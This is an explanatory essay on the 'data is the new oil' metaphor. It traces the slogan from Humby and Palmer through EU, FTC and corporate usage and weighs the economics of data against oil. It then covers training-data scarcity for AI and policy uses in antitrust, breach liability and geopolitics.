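# "Data is the new oil": the metaphor and its critics in AI governance

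## Who first called data the new oil, and what did they mean?

Clive Humby, a British mathematician who analysed shopping habits for a living, coined the slogan "Data is the new oil" in 2006 while speaking to an audience of advertisers. European commissioners, chief executives and newspaper editors took it up. Within about a decade it had become a standard opening for arguments about who should own data, who should share it and how far governments should regulate the companies that collect it.

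Those arguments are now part of AI governance, the laws, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Developers build AI systems out of data, so arguments about who controls data are also about who can build AI. Thinking of data as oil suggests that it already exists and only needs extracting, and that a country without its own supply will depend on one that has it. Those conclusions may be right, but the phrase came from marketing. In *Big Data Is Not Big Oil*, a law-review article that traces the phrase's history, Scholz found no careful study of business practice behind its best-known uses.

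The data in question has also changed since 2006, from the shopping records Humby worked with to training data, the text, images and other records from which AI models learn. A language model learns, roughly, by predicting the next word in a passage, after which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word a little more likely next time. After enough repetitions over a very large body of text, the model can write. Most of the people who made the slogan famous had customers and citizens in mind, and nobody designed it to describe training data.

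"Data is the new oil" is a metaphor, which describes one thing as another. An analogy goes further and infers that because two things are alike, what is true of one is true of the other. For example, one might argue that the United States should break up a data monopoly because it broke up an oil monopoly. An analogy reaches a conclusion, so it can be wrong, not merely stale or misleading like a metaphor. Scholz complains that the business leaders who spread the slogan never explained how far they meant the likeness to extend. That left policymakers free to treat the metaphor as an analogy.

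### The remark and the blog post

Humby's work gave him reason to think about what happens to data after someone collects it. According to *Clive Humby*, a University of Sheffield staff profile, he and his wife, Edwina Dunn, founded dunnhumby in 1989 to work with records of individual purchases, whereas his earlier work had used summaries such as the census. The firm began working with Tesco, the British supermarket chain, in 1994, and Tesco launched its Clubcard loyalty scheme in February 1995. The firm grew from a back bedroom to more than 1,500 people in 30 countries, and Tesco bought it in 2011.

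In 2006 Humby spoke at an event of the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. On 3 November that year Michael Palmer, of the same association, published a blog post called "Data Is the New Oil". It is the earliest written source that later accounts cite, but they disagree about much of the rest. Scholz puts Humby on a panel, while the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, says in *Data as a commodity* that the phrase was the title of a speech. Scholz also gives the wording as "Big Data is the New Oil", though the footnotes there record both Palmer's title and Humby's own claim on LinkedIn without the "big". The shorter version is more likely, since "big data" became a business catchphrase only some years later. None of these accounts cites a recording or a transcript, so it remains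 unclear whether Humby gave a speech or sat on a panel, and exactly what he said.

A more consequential confusion concerns who wrote the explanation that usually accompanies the slogan. It comes from Palmer's post, which *Halo Data* (2023), a book about getting value from data, reproduces. "Data is just like crude", Palmer wrote. Crude is valuable but of no real use until someone turns it into gas, plastic or chemicals, and people must likewise break data down and analyse it before it has value. Writers often quote these sentences as Humby's. Scholz similarly credits Humby with the point that data must be "broken down", but cites only Palmer for it. *Halo Data* credits Palmer, and so does the Observer columnist Naughton in *Big data*, who treats the passage as a later elaboration of Humby's insight.

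Naughton and *Halo Data* have the better case. In the passage as the book reproduces it, Palmer makes the comparison without mentioning Humby. Palmer may have been summarising what the audience had just heard, and Humby's Sheffield profile does say that he drew a parallel with refining, distilling and making by-products. But the profile mentions an honour he received in 2019, so its current text dates from long after the phrase became famous. It is good evidence of what Humby now takes the slogan to mean, but much weaker evidence of what he told the advertisers. Unless a transcript turns up, it makes sense to credit Humby with the slogan and Palmer with the sentences about crude.

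Around 2000, before Humby compared data to oil, Mark Getty said that intellectual property was the oil of the 21st century. Getty was chairman of the picture agency Getty Images and a grandson of the oil magnate J. Paul Getty. *The Oil of the 21st Century*, a project critical of copyright enforcement that took its name from the remark, called it "a direct declaration of war". None of the accounts of Humby's talk mentions Getty, so there is no basis for treating Getty's remark as the source of Humby's. The two also make different points. Getty's comparison was about ownership from the start, since intellectual property is a legal right to stop other people from using something, and a photograph in his archive doesn't need the refining that Humby said data needs.

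### Crude and refined

Palmer's version of the metaphor is about the work needed to make data useful. Raw data "doesn't really do very much", as *Halo Data* puts it. Someone has to clean it, link it to other data, structure it and analyse it before it can yield something like a forecast of demand for medical services or a prediction of what a customer will do next. This was practical advice for his audience of advertisers, whose customer records would earn nothing until somebody worked on them. It also served Palmer's interests, because his firm did that work.

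The passage claims that data is valuable and that it is useless until processed. Humby's profile makes the same two claims, mentioning both the revolution that oil produced in industry and the need for refining. Many later speakers repeated the claim about value but neglected the one about processing.

Meglena Kuneva, the European commissioner for consumers, was early to use the metaphor as a warning rather than a sales pitch. In *Keynote Speech* (2009), delivered to a round table on online profiling in Brussels on 31 March, she called personal data "the new oil of the internet" and the digital world's new currency. She saw the data's value as a reason for alarm. Agence Europe's *Consumer protection in digital world at heart of Commission concerns* (2009), a preview from the day before, reported that she was worried about abuse of personal data and would urge search engines and social networks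 to stop profiling that infringed consumers' privacy.

Two years later, the World Economic Forum printed Kuneva's line beside the introduction to a much more optimistic report, *Personal Data* (2011), produced with the consultancy Bain. The report predicted that personal data would be the new "oil", a valuable resource and "a new asset class touching all aspects of society", and described data as a raw material on a par with capital and labour. The Forum did worry about public trust, and it imagined each person's data held in an account under that person's control, like money in a bank. Calling data an asset class departed from Palmer's comparison with crude oil, which is useless until refined, because an asset is worth something to whoever holds it.

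Neelie Kroes, the European commissioner for digital policy, used oil only as a byword for wealth. Unlike the owner of an oilfield, she wanted to give the resource away. In *Data is the new gold*, a speech of 12 December, Kroes (2011) referred to oil by its nickname, black gold, and said that the best way to get value from data "is to give it away". She was presenting a plan to make public bodies release their data for anyone to reuse, usually for no more than the marginal cost of supplying it. She estimated that public-sector information already generated €32 billion of economic activity a year and that the plan would raise this to about €70 billion. She cited a Danish agency that had cut its fees, after which the number of users rose by 10,000 per cent and the resulting tax revenue came to four times the lost fees. The following September, in a video address to a festival in Helsinki, she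 called data a commodity and "the new oil", with almost no limit to the wonders it could generate. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Rest assured, the EU is behind you* (2012) contains a transcript.

Marketers started the phrase, but these dates suggest that officials were using it before the best-known executives were. This doesn't fit well with the usual story of how it spread, in which, as Scholz tells it, regulators picked it up from corporate leaders. Of Scholz's own examples, the Forum's report and Kroes's gold speech date from 2011, while the venture capitalist Ann Winblad used the line in 2012, and Scholz dates its use by IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, to 2013. Kuneva was earlier than any of them.

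Rometty barely made the comparison. Taft (2013), in *IBM CEO Rometty*, describes her talk at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on 7 March 2013 as her first public speech in the job. In the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation with Ginni Rometty* (2013), she asked the audience to think of data as "the next natural resource", one that could do for the present what steam, oil and electricity did for the industrial age. She added that data, unlike other resources, was not limited, and that what people did with steam or oil, not access alone, had decided the winners. Rometty, whose company sold tools for processing data, was making a point close to Palmer's about refining.

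SiliconANGLE's *IBM’s CEO Says Big Data is Like Oil* (2013) credits the comparison to Rometty in its headline, but its only direct quotation about oil comes from Abhishek Mehta, founder of the analytics firm Tresata, who was explaining her choice of words. Mehta said that oil had powered the last industrial revolution and data would power this one. Scholz cites the article as the source for Rometty's use of the analogy, so a commentator's explanation is again credited to someone more famous, as happened with Palmer and Humby.

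### Who controls the flow

In the same year, Julie Brill, a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission, the agency for consumer protection and competition, used similar imagery to criticize the practice. Her speech *Reclaim Your Name* (Brill, 2013) described people adding all day long to "bursting veins from which data miners are pulling pure gold". Her main example was the retailer Target, which had developed a score to predict from purchases whether a customer was pregnant and when the baby was due, so that it could send her the right coupons. Brill argued that the whole point of such projects is to make sensitive predictions from innocuous information.

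Target used the same kind of data Humby's firm had worked with, shop purchases that a company can tie to a person, and turning them into a pregnancy score is refining in exactly Palmer's sense. Brill thought the danger came from this refining. She returned to the theme in October, and NYU-Poly's *FTC Commissioner Brill Warns About Cyberspace Big Data Abuse* (2013) reports her explaining how brokers "mine" data from sites such as Facebook and WebMD and then sell it.

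Scholz treats everyday talk of "mining" data as a sign of the oil slogan's influence and points out that US rules on Medicaid fraud define the term. This is weak evidence, because computer scientists were already calling their work data mining in the 1990s. The word also fits gold better than oil, most of which comes from wells.

By 2017 the emphasis had moved to the companies that controlled the data. In May of that year, The Economist's leader *The world's most valuable resource is no longer oil, but data* called data "the oil of the digital era" and named the firms that dealt in it: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, which together made more than $25 billion in net profit in a single quarter. The leader was about competition law, and it drew the comparison with oil because regulators a century earlier had stepped in against the companies that controlled oil's flow. A few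 months later the BBC took the coverage as proof that the idea had become fashionable in policy circles.

The BBC headlined that piece *Data is not the new oil*, but people kept using the slogan. Scholz notes that the head of Mastercard repeated it to an audience in Saudi Arabia in October 2017.

The older meanings are still in use. *Ode to open data*, a page on the European Union's official data portal, data.europa.eu, compares data to oil because both need work before anyone can use them fully. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office instead uses the phrase "vital commodity", illustrated with an oil rig at sunset. So a speaker who says that data is the new oil may be recommending better analysis, more investment or tighter control.

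Canada's recent policy shares the concern with control but doesn't use the oil metaphor. *ALL IN 2026 : Ottawa veut bâtir l’IA au Canada* (Fortin, 2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told a conference in Montréal that Canada must keep more control of its infrastructure, computing capacity and data. In late November the government added such conditions to the guide to its AI Compute Access Fund. According to *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (Geist, 2026), a "sovereign" provider of computing power must incorporate in Canada, have Canadians as its ultimate owners and decision-makers, run its infrastructure there, and process and store data there. Geist thinks this still falls short of the government's own standard.

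Those conditions don't mention petroleum, but they treat data much as The Economist did, as a resource whose holder matters, and they also concern where it is stored. It would be a mistake to credit the slogan with producing them, because a government can want data at home to protect privacy, or to keep it out of reach of foreign courts, without thinking about oil.

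## How is data like oil, and how is it different?

Palmer's point about refining applies to AI at least as well as it did to advertising. A million labelled photographs are no use for recognising pedestrians until an engineer trains a model on them. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) defines data as an input to production, like labour, and the software trained on it as an idea, meaning a set of instructions for making something.

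Data also resembles oil in that many industries use it. Engineers turn scans into diagnoses, driving records into self-driving software and purchases into advertising. As with oil, a few firms can end up holding most of it. A 2019 review for the British government called data "a driver of concentration and a barrier to competition" in digital markets, a line quoted in *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020).

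Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D still reject the comparison in the book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026). They think it was harmless as a remark about supply chains but is wrong "on every economic property that matters" as a basis for policy. They compare oil and data on rivalry, excludability, the cost of one more unit, how value adds up, ageing and externalities. Oil and data do differ on all six, but Darapaneni et al. overstate the difference in excludability and understate oil's externalities.

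### A thousand barrels and a thousand records

Economists call oil a rival good, because one person's use leaves less for others, and data non-rival, because it can be copied. If ten refiners share 1,000 barrels of crude equally, each gets 100, and an eleventh refiner would cut everyone's share to about 91. If ten firms each receive a copy of the same 1,000 customer records, an eleventh can have all 1,000 too without taking any from the others. Jones and Tonetti also contrast data with a barrel of oil in *Consumers should own their data*, and add that hospitals can't all employ the world's best radiologist at once, but they could all train software on the best set of scans.

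The eleventh firm may still harm the other ten commercially by using the records to win their customers. Their copies would be intact but earn less. Firms therefore have a reason to keep records to themselves, which they can do only if the records are excludable, meaning that a holder can keep others from using them.

Companies can restrict access to data with encryption, contracts, paywalls and secrecy, much as an oil company uses fences and valves. Darapaneni and colleagues call data only partly excludable because copies leak, and a company can't recover a leaked file the way it could recover a stolen tanker. Jones and Tonetti suggest, however, that large datasets may be easier to guard than ideas. Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, so machine learning methods are widely known, while each developer of self-driving cars keeps its driving data private. If one firm in the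 example locks up all 1,000 records, the other nine have none, which leaves them worse off than the refiners with 100 barrels each. The best defence of the oil comparison is that a firm can control the flow of data even though data doesn't run out, and who controlled that flow was The Economist's worry in 2017.

Unlike another barrel of oil, which costs money to pump and refine, another copy of the records costs almost nothing, although collecting them may have cost a great deal. If collection cost £10,000 and the ten firms pay £1,000 each, the collector breaks even. But if any buyer can resell copies, competition will push the price down towards the cost of copying, and nobody will collect records for that price. So the collector may need some secrecy or legal protection to have a reason to start. Kroes could recommend charging only the marginal cost because taxpayers had already paid to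 collect the public data she wanted to release.

Data also loses value as it ages, unlike crude oil in a reservoir. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Valavi and others that put the effective half-life of text used to train language models at about seven years. At that rate, 1,000 seven-year-old documents would be about as useful for training as 500 new ones. Old data can even make a model less accurate if the world has changed since. The rate varies between kinds of data, though. Advertisers pay for signals about behaviour that lose their value within days, while lenders want long histories.

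### Rising or falling returns

Two barrels of oil are worth about twice as much as one, but Darapaneni and colleagues argue that two linked datasets can be worth far more than the sum of their separate values, because together they support inferences that neither supports alone. For example, linking a pharmacy's sales records to a register of hospital admissions might show that a drug makes people ill. Their book also cites a 2023 study of search engines by Schaefer and Sapi in which, by the book's account, each extra observation was worth more to a firm that already held a lot of data.

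Other evidence suggests diminishing returns. Jones and Tonetti fitted curves to image-recognition experiments at Google and Facebook, the largest with 300 million images. On average, doubling the number of images cut the error rate by only about 6 per cent. They also describe a study in which Amazon's sales forecasts improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on a product, but not much as the number of products in a category grew. Farboodi and Veldkamp, two economists they discuss, treat the returns as bounded because, in their account, data helps a firm by reducing its forecasting errors, which can't fall below zero.

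These findings are more compatible than they seem. Adding more weeks of the same sales figures can bring diminishing returns, while linking two kinds of records can bring a large gain. The return to one firm also differs from the return to a whole economy, where a dataset of modest value to each user may be worth a lot in total because many can use it at once.

### Who should own data that everyone could use?

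Jones and Tonetti built a model around that last possibility. In it, many firms each make their own product, and every unit that customers consume generates one unit of data. A firm's output is its labour multiplied by D^η, where D is the data it uses and η (eta) is a small number that measures how much data matters. Some of that data comes from the firm's own customers and some from everyone else's:

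D = [αx + (1 − α)zN] × Y

Y is the output of each firm and N is the number of firms. Each firm uses a share x of its own customers' data and can use a share z of other firms' data, and α is the weight on its own data. N appears only next to z, so a larger economy gives a firm more data to learn from only if other firms share theirs.

If ten firms each use all of their own data and α is one half, D rises from half of Y without sharing to 5.5 times Y with full sharing, an elevenfold increase relative to output. Jones and Tonetti set η at 0.06, so the extra data raises output per worker by only about 17 per cent, including the effect of the further data that higher output generates. Returns to data diminish steeply for any one firm, but all ten firms gain from sharing data that already exists.

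Sharing data also has drawbacks. People dislike losing privacy, and Jones and Tonetti assume that sharing all of a person's data with every firm is as bad for that person as a 10 per cent cut in consumption. As competitors learn more about a firm, one of them also becomes more likely to replace it.

Firms that own data share too little of it because of this danger of replacement. A firm weighs the price it can get for its data against the risk of helping a rival. In the numerical example, a firm that sold all its data could expect to last only five years. Its shareholders would lose their investment, but society would lose much less, because a new firm would keep making the product. So the firm holds back data that others could use well. It also uses all its own data internally, because its customers bear the loss of privacy.

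The 2019 working paper compares the best possible outcome with three legal regimes. Welfare in the last column combines consumption and privacy.

| Regime | Data the collecting firm uses | Data other firms use | Welfare, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms own data | 100% | 13% | 92.5% |
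| Firms own data but may not sell it | 100% | 0% | 39.6% |

Consumer ownership comes close to the best outcome because consumers care about their own privacy but also gain by selling their data to many buyers. A ban on sales does so badly largely because it sets z to zero, which removes N from the formula. The published article, *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020), also finds that consumer ownership can be close to optimal. In its summary of the article, the American Economic Association (2020) puts firms' sales to competitors at 25 per cent of what consumers would sell, close to the working paper's ratio of 13 to 49.

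Jones and Tonetti say their numbers are illustrative. They derive η from what they call a casual guess that data accounts for no more than 5 per cent of national income. They also assume that every firm's data is equally useful to every other firm, which fits radiology better than a whole economy. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that their conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry.

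The model also makes a less obvious assumption that matters more for policy, which is that consumers can't promise to sell their data to only one firm. If they could, a carmaker would pay its customers for exclusive access and hoard the data again, even though consumers owned it. Anyone who uses the model to argue for consumer ownership therefore also needs a ban on exclusive deals, or a reason to think that such promises wouldn't hold. Darapaneni and colleagues correctly report the ranking of the regimes and sensibly add that selling must be cheap and easy, since intermediaries in the model handle sales at practically no cost.

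### What one person's data reveals about another

Sharing data can create an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in a transaction. Because people resemble one another, a company can use some people's data to learn about someone who has told it nothing. Jones and Tonetti, however, treat privacy mainly as a matter between a person and the firms that use that person's data.

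Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, explain the consequences with two platform users, here called Ann and Beth, who are so alike that data about either reveals almost everything about the other. The platform values information about each of them at 1. Ann values her privacy at one half, so she sells. Beth values hers at, say, 3, but Ann's data has already exposed her. Refusing to sell would protect almost nothing, so Beth accepts a price near zero. Her data exposes Ann in turn, so Ann's price also collapses, and the platform gets both women's data for almost nothing.

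The platform has gained 2 while Ann and Beth have lost 3.5 between them, so the three together are worse off by 1.5, even though neither woman made a mistake. The low price of data is therefore poor evidence that people care little about privacy. Competition between platforms doesn't fix the problem and may make it worse. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that an intermediary transform people's data before a platform receives it, to remove whatever it reveals about others. This differs from anonymisation, which hides the person who shared the data.

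The loss in this example depends on how much Beth values her privacy. If she valued it at 1 or less, selling both sets of data would be efficient. Darapaneni and colleagues leave out this condition when they cite the paper for the claim that people share too much.

They also call the externality negative and cite Bergemann and colleagues, but that paper finds it can be positive or negative. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, consumers have only a rough idea of what a product is worth to them. Pooling many people's data can filter out their errors and help each of them choose better, much as the navigation app Waze uses other drivers' journeys to suggest a route. A seller can also use the pooled data to estimate how much people with similar histories will pay.

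Whether consumers gain from pooling their data depends on what they have in common. If they want the same things and already know what they want, they learn little from pooling, and it mostly helps the seller set prices. Yet a data company profits most in this case, because each person's data adds little to everyone else's, so the company can buy it cheaply. If people's tastes differ but they make the same errors, pooling would help them, but the company may not profit from it, so a market can lead to too little trade in data as well as too much.

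Oil has externalities too. Burning it warms the whole planet, though Darapaneni and colleagues list its externalities as local and mention spills. The early American oil industry also had a problem much like Beth's. Under a doctrine called the rule of capture, landowners could keep whatever came up their own wells, including oil that had drained from under a neighbour's land. Landowners who left their oil in the ground could lose it to a neighbour who was pumping, so everyone pumped.

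Still, the platform can learn about Beth without receiving any data from her. A law that requires consent to collect data doesn't protect her, because Ann validly consented to the sale of her own data. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude from this, their strongest argument against the oil analogy, that governments should regulate what companies infer as well as what they collect.

### Is AI using up its data?

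In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever called data the fossil fuel of AI in a talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He argued that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would end in its familiar form because computing power kept growing but there is only one internet. He expected developers to turn to other methods, including synthetic data, which models generate themselves.

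Epoch AI, a research institute, had already tried to measure the reserve of text. In 2022 it expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, it estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, it expected developers to be using the entire stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

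Unlike burning oil, training on text doesn't use it up, so other developers and later models can learn from the same text. Developers instead run short of text that their models haven't already learned from. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that models could train on the same text about four times and learn almost as much as from an equal amount of new text. Further repetition helped less and less, and eventually not at all.

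Developers can also find data outside the web. *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 report by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes AI companies buying used books in bulk. Single orders ranged from 1,000 to a million books, and booksellers' sales had risen about fivefold within months. These purchases suggest that the companies still want more text than they have.

Synthetic data is cheaper but riskier. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Gal and colleagues, 2024) found that indiscriminate training on models' output causes irreversible defects. Rare material disappears, because a model that has seldom seen an unusual phrase may never produce it, and a successor that learns only from this output won't see it at all. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a later study that also found a gradual decline, along with a way to contain it.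 The result depends on the training being indiscriminate, and a developer can be more selective by keeping human text in the mix, running the programs that a model writes and discarding the ones that fail.

The data shortage hasn't stopped progress so far. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Loss has fallen over time at both Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, and OpenAI.

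Models have also become more capable without getting better at predicting text. A Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 with the same loss, or prediction error, of about 0.904, but with scores of 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below o1. Loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This stage requires problems and a way to check the answers more than it requires new human prose. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an assessment from the evaluation group METR, found rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research.

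Epoch's estimate could still be right, since its range runs to 2032. A falling loss also doesn't show whether developers found more text or got more out of the text they had. But reinforcement learning, the training stage that Kaplan says teaches models to solve science problems and write code, relies much less on new human text, so the finite supply of that text is a poor reason to expect AI to stall.

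## What policies has the comparison been used to support?

People who compare data to oil have used different parts of oil's history to support four policies. Some cite oil monopolies to argue that dominant companies should share data with competitors, or oil spills to argue that companies should pay for the data they leak. Those who cite struggles over supply want their country to gather more data than its rivals. The foreign companies that grew rich on other countries' wells are the usual example for people who want every country to keep its data at home. No government could follow all of this advice, since data that never leaves a country is of little use to foreign competitors.

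### Sharing instead of breaking up

In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil, which had controlled most American refining. The Economist recalled that case in an editorial on 6 May 2017, but opposed breaking up Google or Facebook. It argued that size alone is not a crime, that many of the companies' services are free and that consumers like them. It also doubted that a break-up would last. A company with more users collects more data, which improves its product and attracts still more users, so if regulators split Google into five "Googlets", one of them would eventually become dominant.

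The editorial used the comparison with oil to argue that governments should restrain whoever controls a vital resource. It based its choice of remedy on a difference between the two, which is that data attracts more data in a way that oil doesn't attract more oil. A strict analogy with Standard Oil would have led to a break-up, which the editorial rejected.

The Economist proposed that regulators reviewing a merger count the data each company holds as well as its size, and treat a very high price as a sign that a big company is buying off a future competitor. Facebook had paid $22 billion for WhatsApp, a messaging app with fewer than 60 employees and almost no revenue. The Economist also wanted people to have more control over the data they supply. Governments could make companies reveal what data they hold and how much they earn from it, and could require them to share certain kinds of data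 if users consent, as Europe was doing with bank records. The Economist conceded the main objection, that more sharing could threaten privacy.

Regulators have since taken up some of the advice on mergers. In December 2020 the European Commission let Google buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, only after Google promised not to use European users' health data for advertising for ten years. US regulators tried to undo Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp but lost in November 2025, when a judge found they had not proved that Meta, formerly Facebook, still had a monopoly, partly because of competition from TikTok. The Economist had predicted that data would make this kind of challenge from a newcomer less likely.

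Compulsory sharing has gone further, at least in Europe. On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to start sharing anonymised search data with some rivals by January 2027 (AP, 2026, *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android*). The recipients can include rival search engines and AI chatbots that search the web (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). The terms include daily records, five years of access, prices based on cost, and locations no more precise than regions that typically have between 150,000 and 800,000 inhabitants (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*).

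The hardest question was which searches to leave out. Google wanted a filter that would have removed more than 90 per cent of unique queries. A small search engine needs unusual queries most, because it sees too few of them to learn which results people want. But unusual queries are also the most likely to identify someone, for example by combining a surname, a village and an illness. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters tracked down one user from her searches.

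Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, objected that the order would expose private searches to unfamiliar companies without users' knowledge or consent. Google has an obvious interest in objecting, but the order does depart from The Economist's proposal, which relied on consent, whereas the Commission relies on anonymisation. On 29 September Google sued and asked an EU court in Luxembourg to suspend the order, as The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports.

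American judges have also declined to break up Google. In September 2025 the judge in the government's search case let the company keep the Chrome browser but ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. A year later another judge refused to make Google sell its advertising technology business and restricted its conduct instead, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*. Vaheesan thinks both judges were too lenient (*The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, 2026). His employer, the Open Markets Institute, had filed briefs supporting the government.

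Neither side has accepted the search ruling. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

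These orders resemble what The Economist recommended, but that doesn't show that the oil comparison led to them. They make more sense without the comparison, because data is non-rival. Google can give competitors a copy of its search records and keep using its own, whereas a court could not have given Standard Oil's crude to competitors without taking it from Standard Oil.

### Spills and glass houses

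In the law-review article *The Glass House Effect*, Hirsch (2014) uses the comparison to draw attention to the damage that oil does, whereas most people who call data the new oil mean that it is valuable. Hirsch compares a large store of personal data to an oil tanker that hackers, criminals or simple mistakes could wreck, and looks to environmental law for ways to prevent such a wreck.

His model for data breaches is the Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Under the Act, whoever is responsible for a spill must pay for the clean-up and the damage, up to a limit, even if they were not careless. The Act also required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a ship can hit a rock without losing its cargo. Applied to data, the first rule would make a company that loses people's records pay for the harm. Encryption works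 much like a second hull, because a thief who gets through the outer defences still can't read the records without the key.

Without liability, a company has too little reason to prevent harm to other people. If better security would cost £1 million and prevent a breach that has a 40 per cent chance of happening and would cost customers £5 million, the expected loss is £2 million and the security is worth buying. But a company that had to pay only a tenth of its customers' losses would expect to save just £200,000, so it wouldn't buy the security. Under full liability it would expect to save the whole £2 million, and its interest would match everyone else's.

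The £5 million is hard to work out. Oil leaves a visible slick that investigators can often trace to a ship. Someone whose details have leaked from six companies usually can't show which leak led to a fraud, and may suffer no harm for years. A clean-up crew can also recover some of the oil, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a file.

Since 2020, California's privacy law has let residents claim statutory damages, initially $100 to $750 each, without having to prove the amount of their loss. They can claim when thieves take unencrypted personal records that a company failed to protect with reasonable security. This comes close to the Oil Pollution Act's combination of liability for spills and mandatory double hulls, though the California law requires some fault on the company's part. Legislators could have reached the same rule from ordinary negligence law, without comparing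 data to oil.

The "glass house" in Hirsch's title is a play on the greenhouse effect. One car's exhaust does no noticeable harm to the climate, and one more purchase record does little to anyone's privacy. Both do harm as they accumulate, and enough records leave people living as though in glass houses. Liability for data breaches doesn't address this harm, because it can occur without a breach. Target's pregnancy score, for instance, used records that the company held lawfully and had not lost.

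Hirsch turns to clean-energy policy to address this slower harm. Under that policy, governments support technologies that supply power with less pollution. The equivalent for data is support for methods that extract useful information while revealing less about individuals. One such method, differential privacy, adds random noise to published statistics so that they are almost the same whether or not any one person's record is included. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, and the American and British governments later ran prize competitions for related techniques.

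Clean energy can replace oil because people want heat and light and don't care what produces them. Similarly, some users of data don't need to identify anyone, such as a health agency that wants to know how common a disease is. Target, however, wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. Cleaner technology can't prevent exposure when identifying people is the purpose, so such cases need a ban, a tax or a requirement of consent. *Data Pollution* (2019), by the American law professor Omri Ben-Shahar, considers taxing data collection much as economists propose taxing carbon.

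### The Saudi Arabia of data

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, applied the comparison to countries. If data is the new oil, he wrote, "China is the new Saudi Arabia." In *AI Superpowers* (2018), he argued that the main discoveries in AI were already public, so the advantage would go to whoever had the most data. Hundreds of millions of people in China produced such data by using their phones to shop, pay and get around.

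In *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies*, Ryseff (2020) described a widespread worry that China's larger population and weak privacy controls would give it a lasting lead in data for military AI, and proposed that the United States work with its allies in response. The same worry could equally support weaker privacy laws at home or limits on the data China can buy. Since April 2025 the US Justice Department has banned sales of bulk sensitive data about Americans, including genetic and location records, to buyers in China and several other countries, though mainly because of the risk of espionage.

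Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) replied to Lee in *Messier than Oil* (2020). It argued that a data advantage depends on which country first has data ready for a particular use, so comparing how much raw data each produces cannot settle which is ahead. Data is ready when it has been stored, cleaned and labelled so that an algorithm can learn from it. CSET expected China's access to commercial data to help it little on the battlefield. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the study from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a self-driving tank. Even if the Chinese government requisitioned every recording of city traffic, the recordings would not help the tank cross ground full of shell holes.

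Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, also disliked the oil comparison and preferred to think of data as "mineral ore" (quoted in War on the Rocks). *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) puts the same emphasis on preparation. It argues that armed forces should compete at collecting and processing data and deploying the resulting models, not merely at building larger models from larger datasets.

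CSET's claim that commercial data and models transfer poorly to military use has held up less well than its main point. The claim is still true of the tank, but a language model trained on public text can summarise intelligence reports or write software for an army as well as it can for a bank. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American developers of such models. The military use of these models doesn't support Lee's argument, because developers in both countries can collect most of the training text from the same internet.

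Lee's argument has better support in narrower fields. In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that Chinese facial-recognition companies whose government contracts gave them access to more surveillance data went on to produce more commercial software than those with other government contracts. The state's cameras therefore did provide a data advantage in recognising faces in Chinese streets. This is consistent with CSET's approach, which considers one application at a time.

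A 2026 dispute is a harder test for Lee's argument, because it concerns Chinese developers who wanted American data. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher" model. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a version of Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

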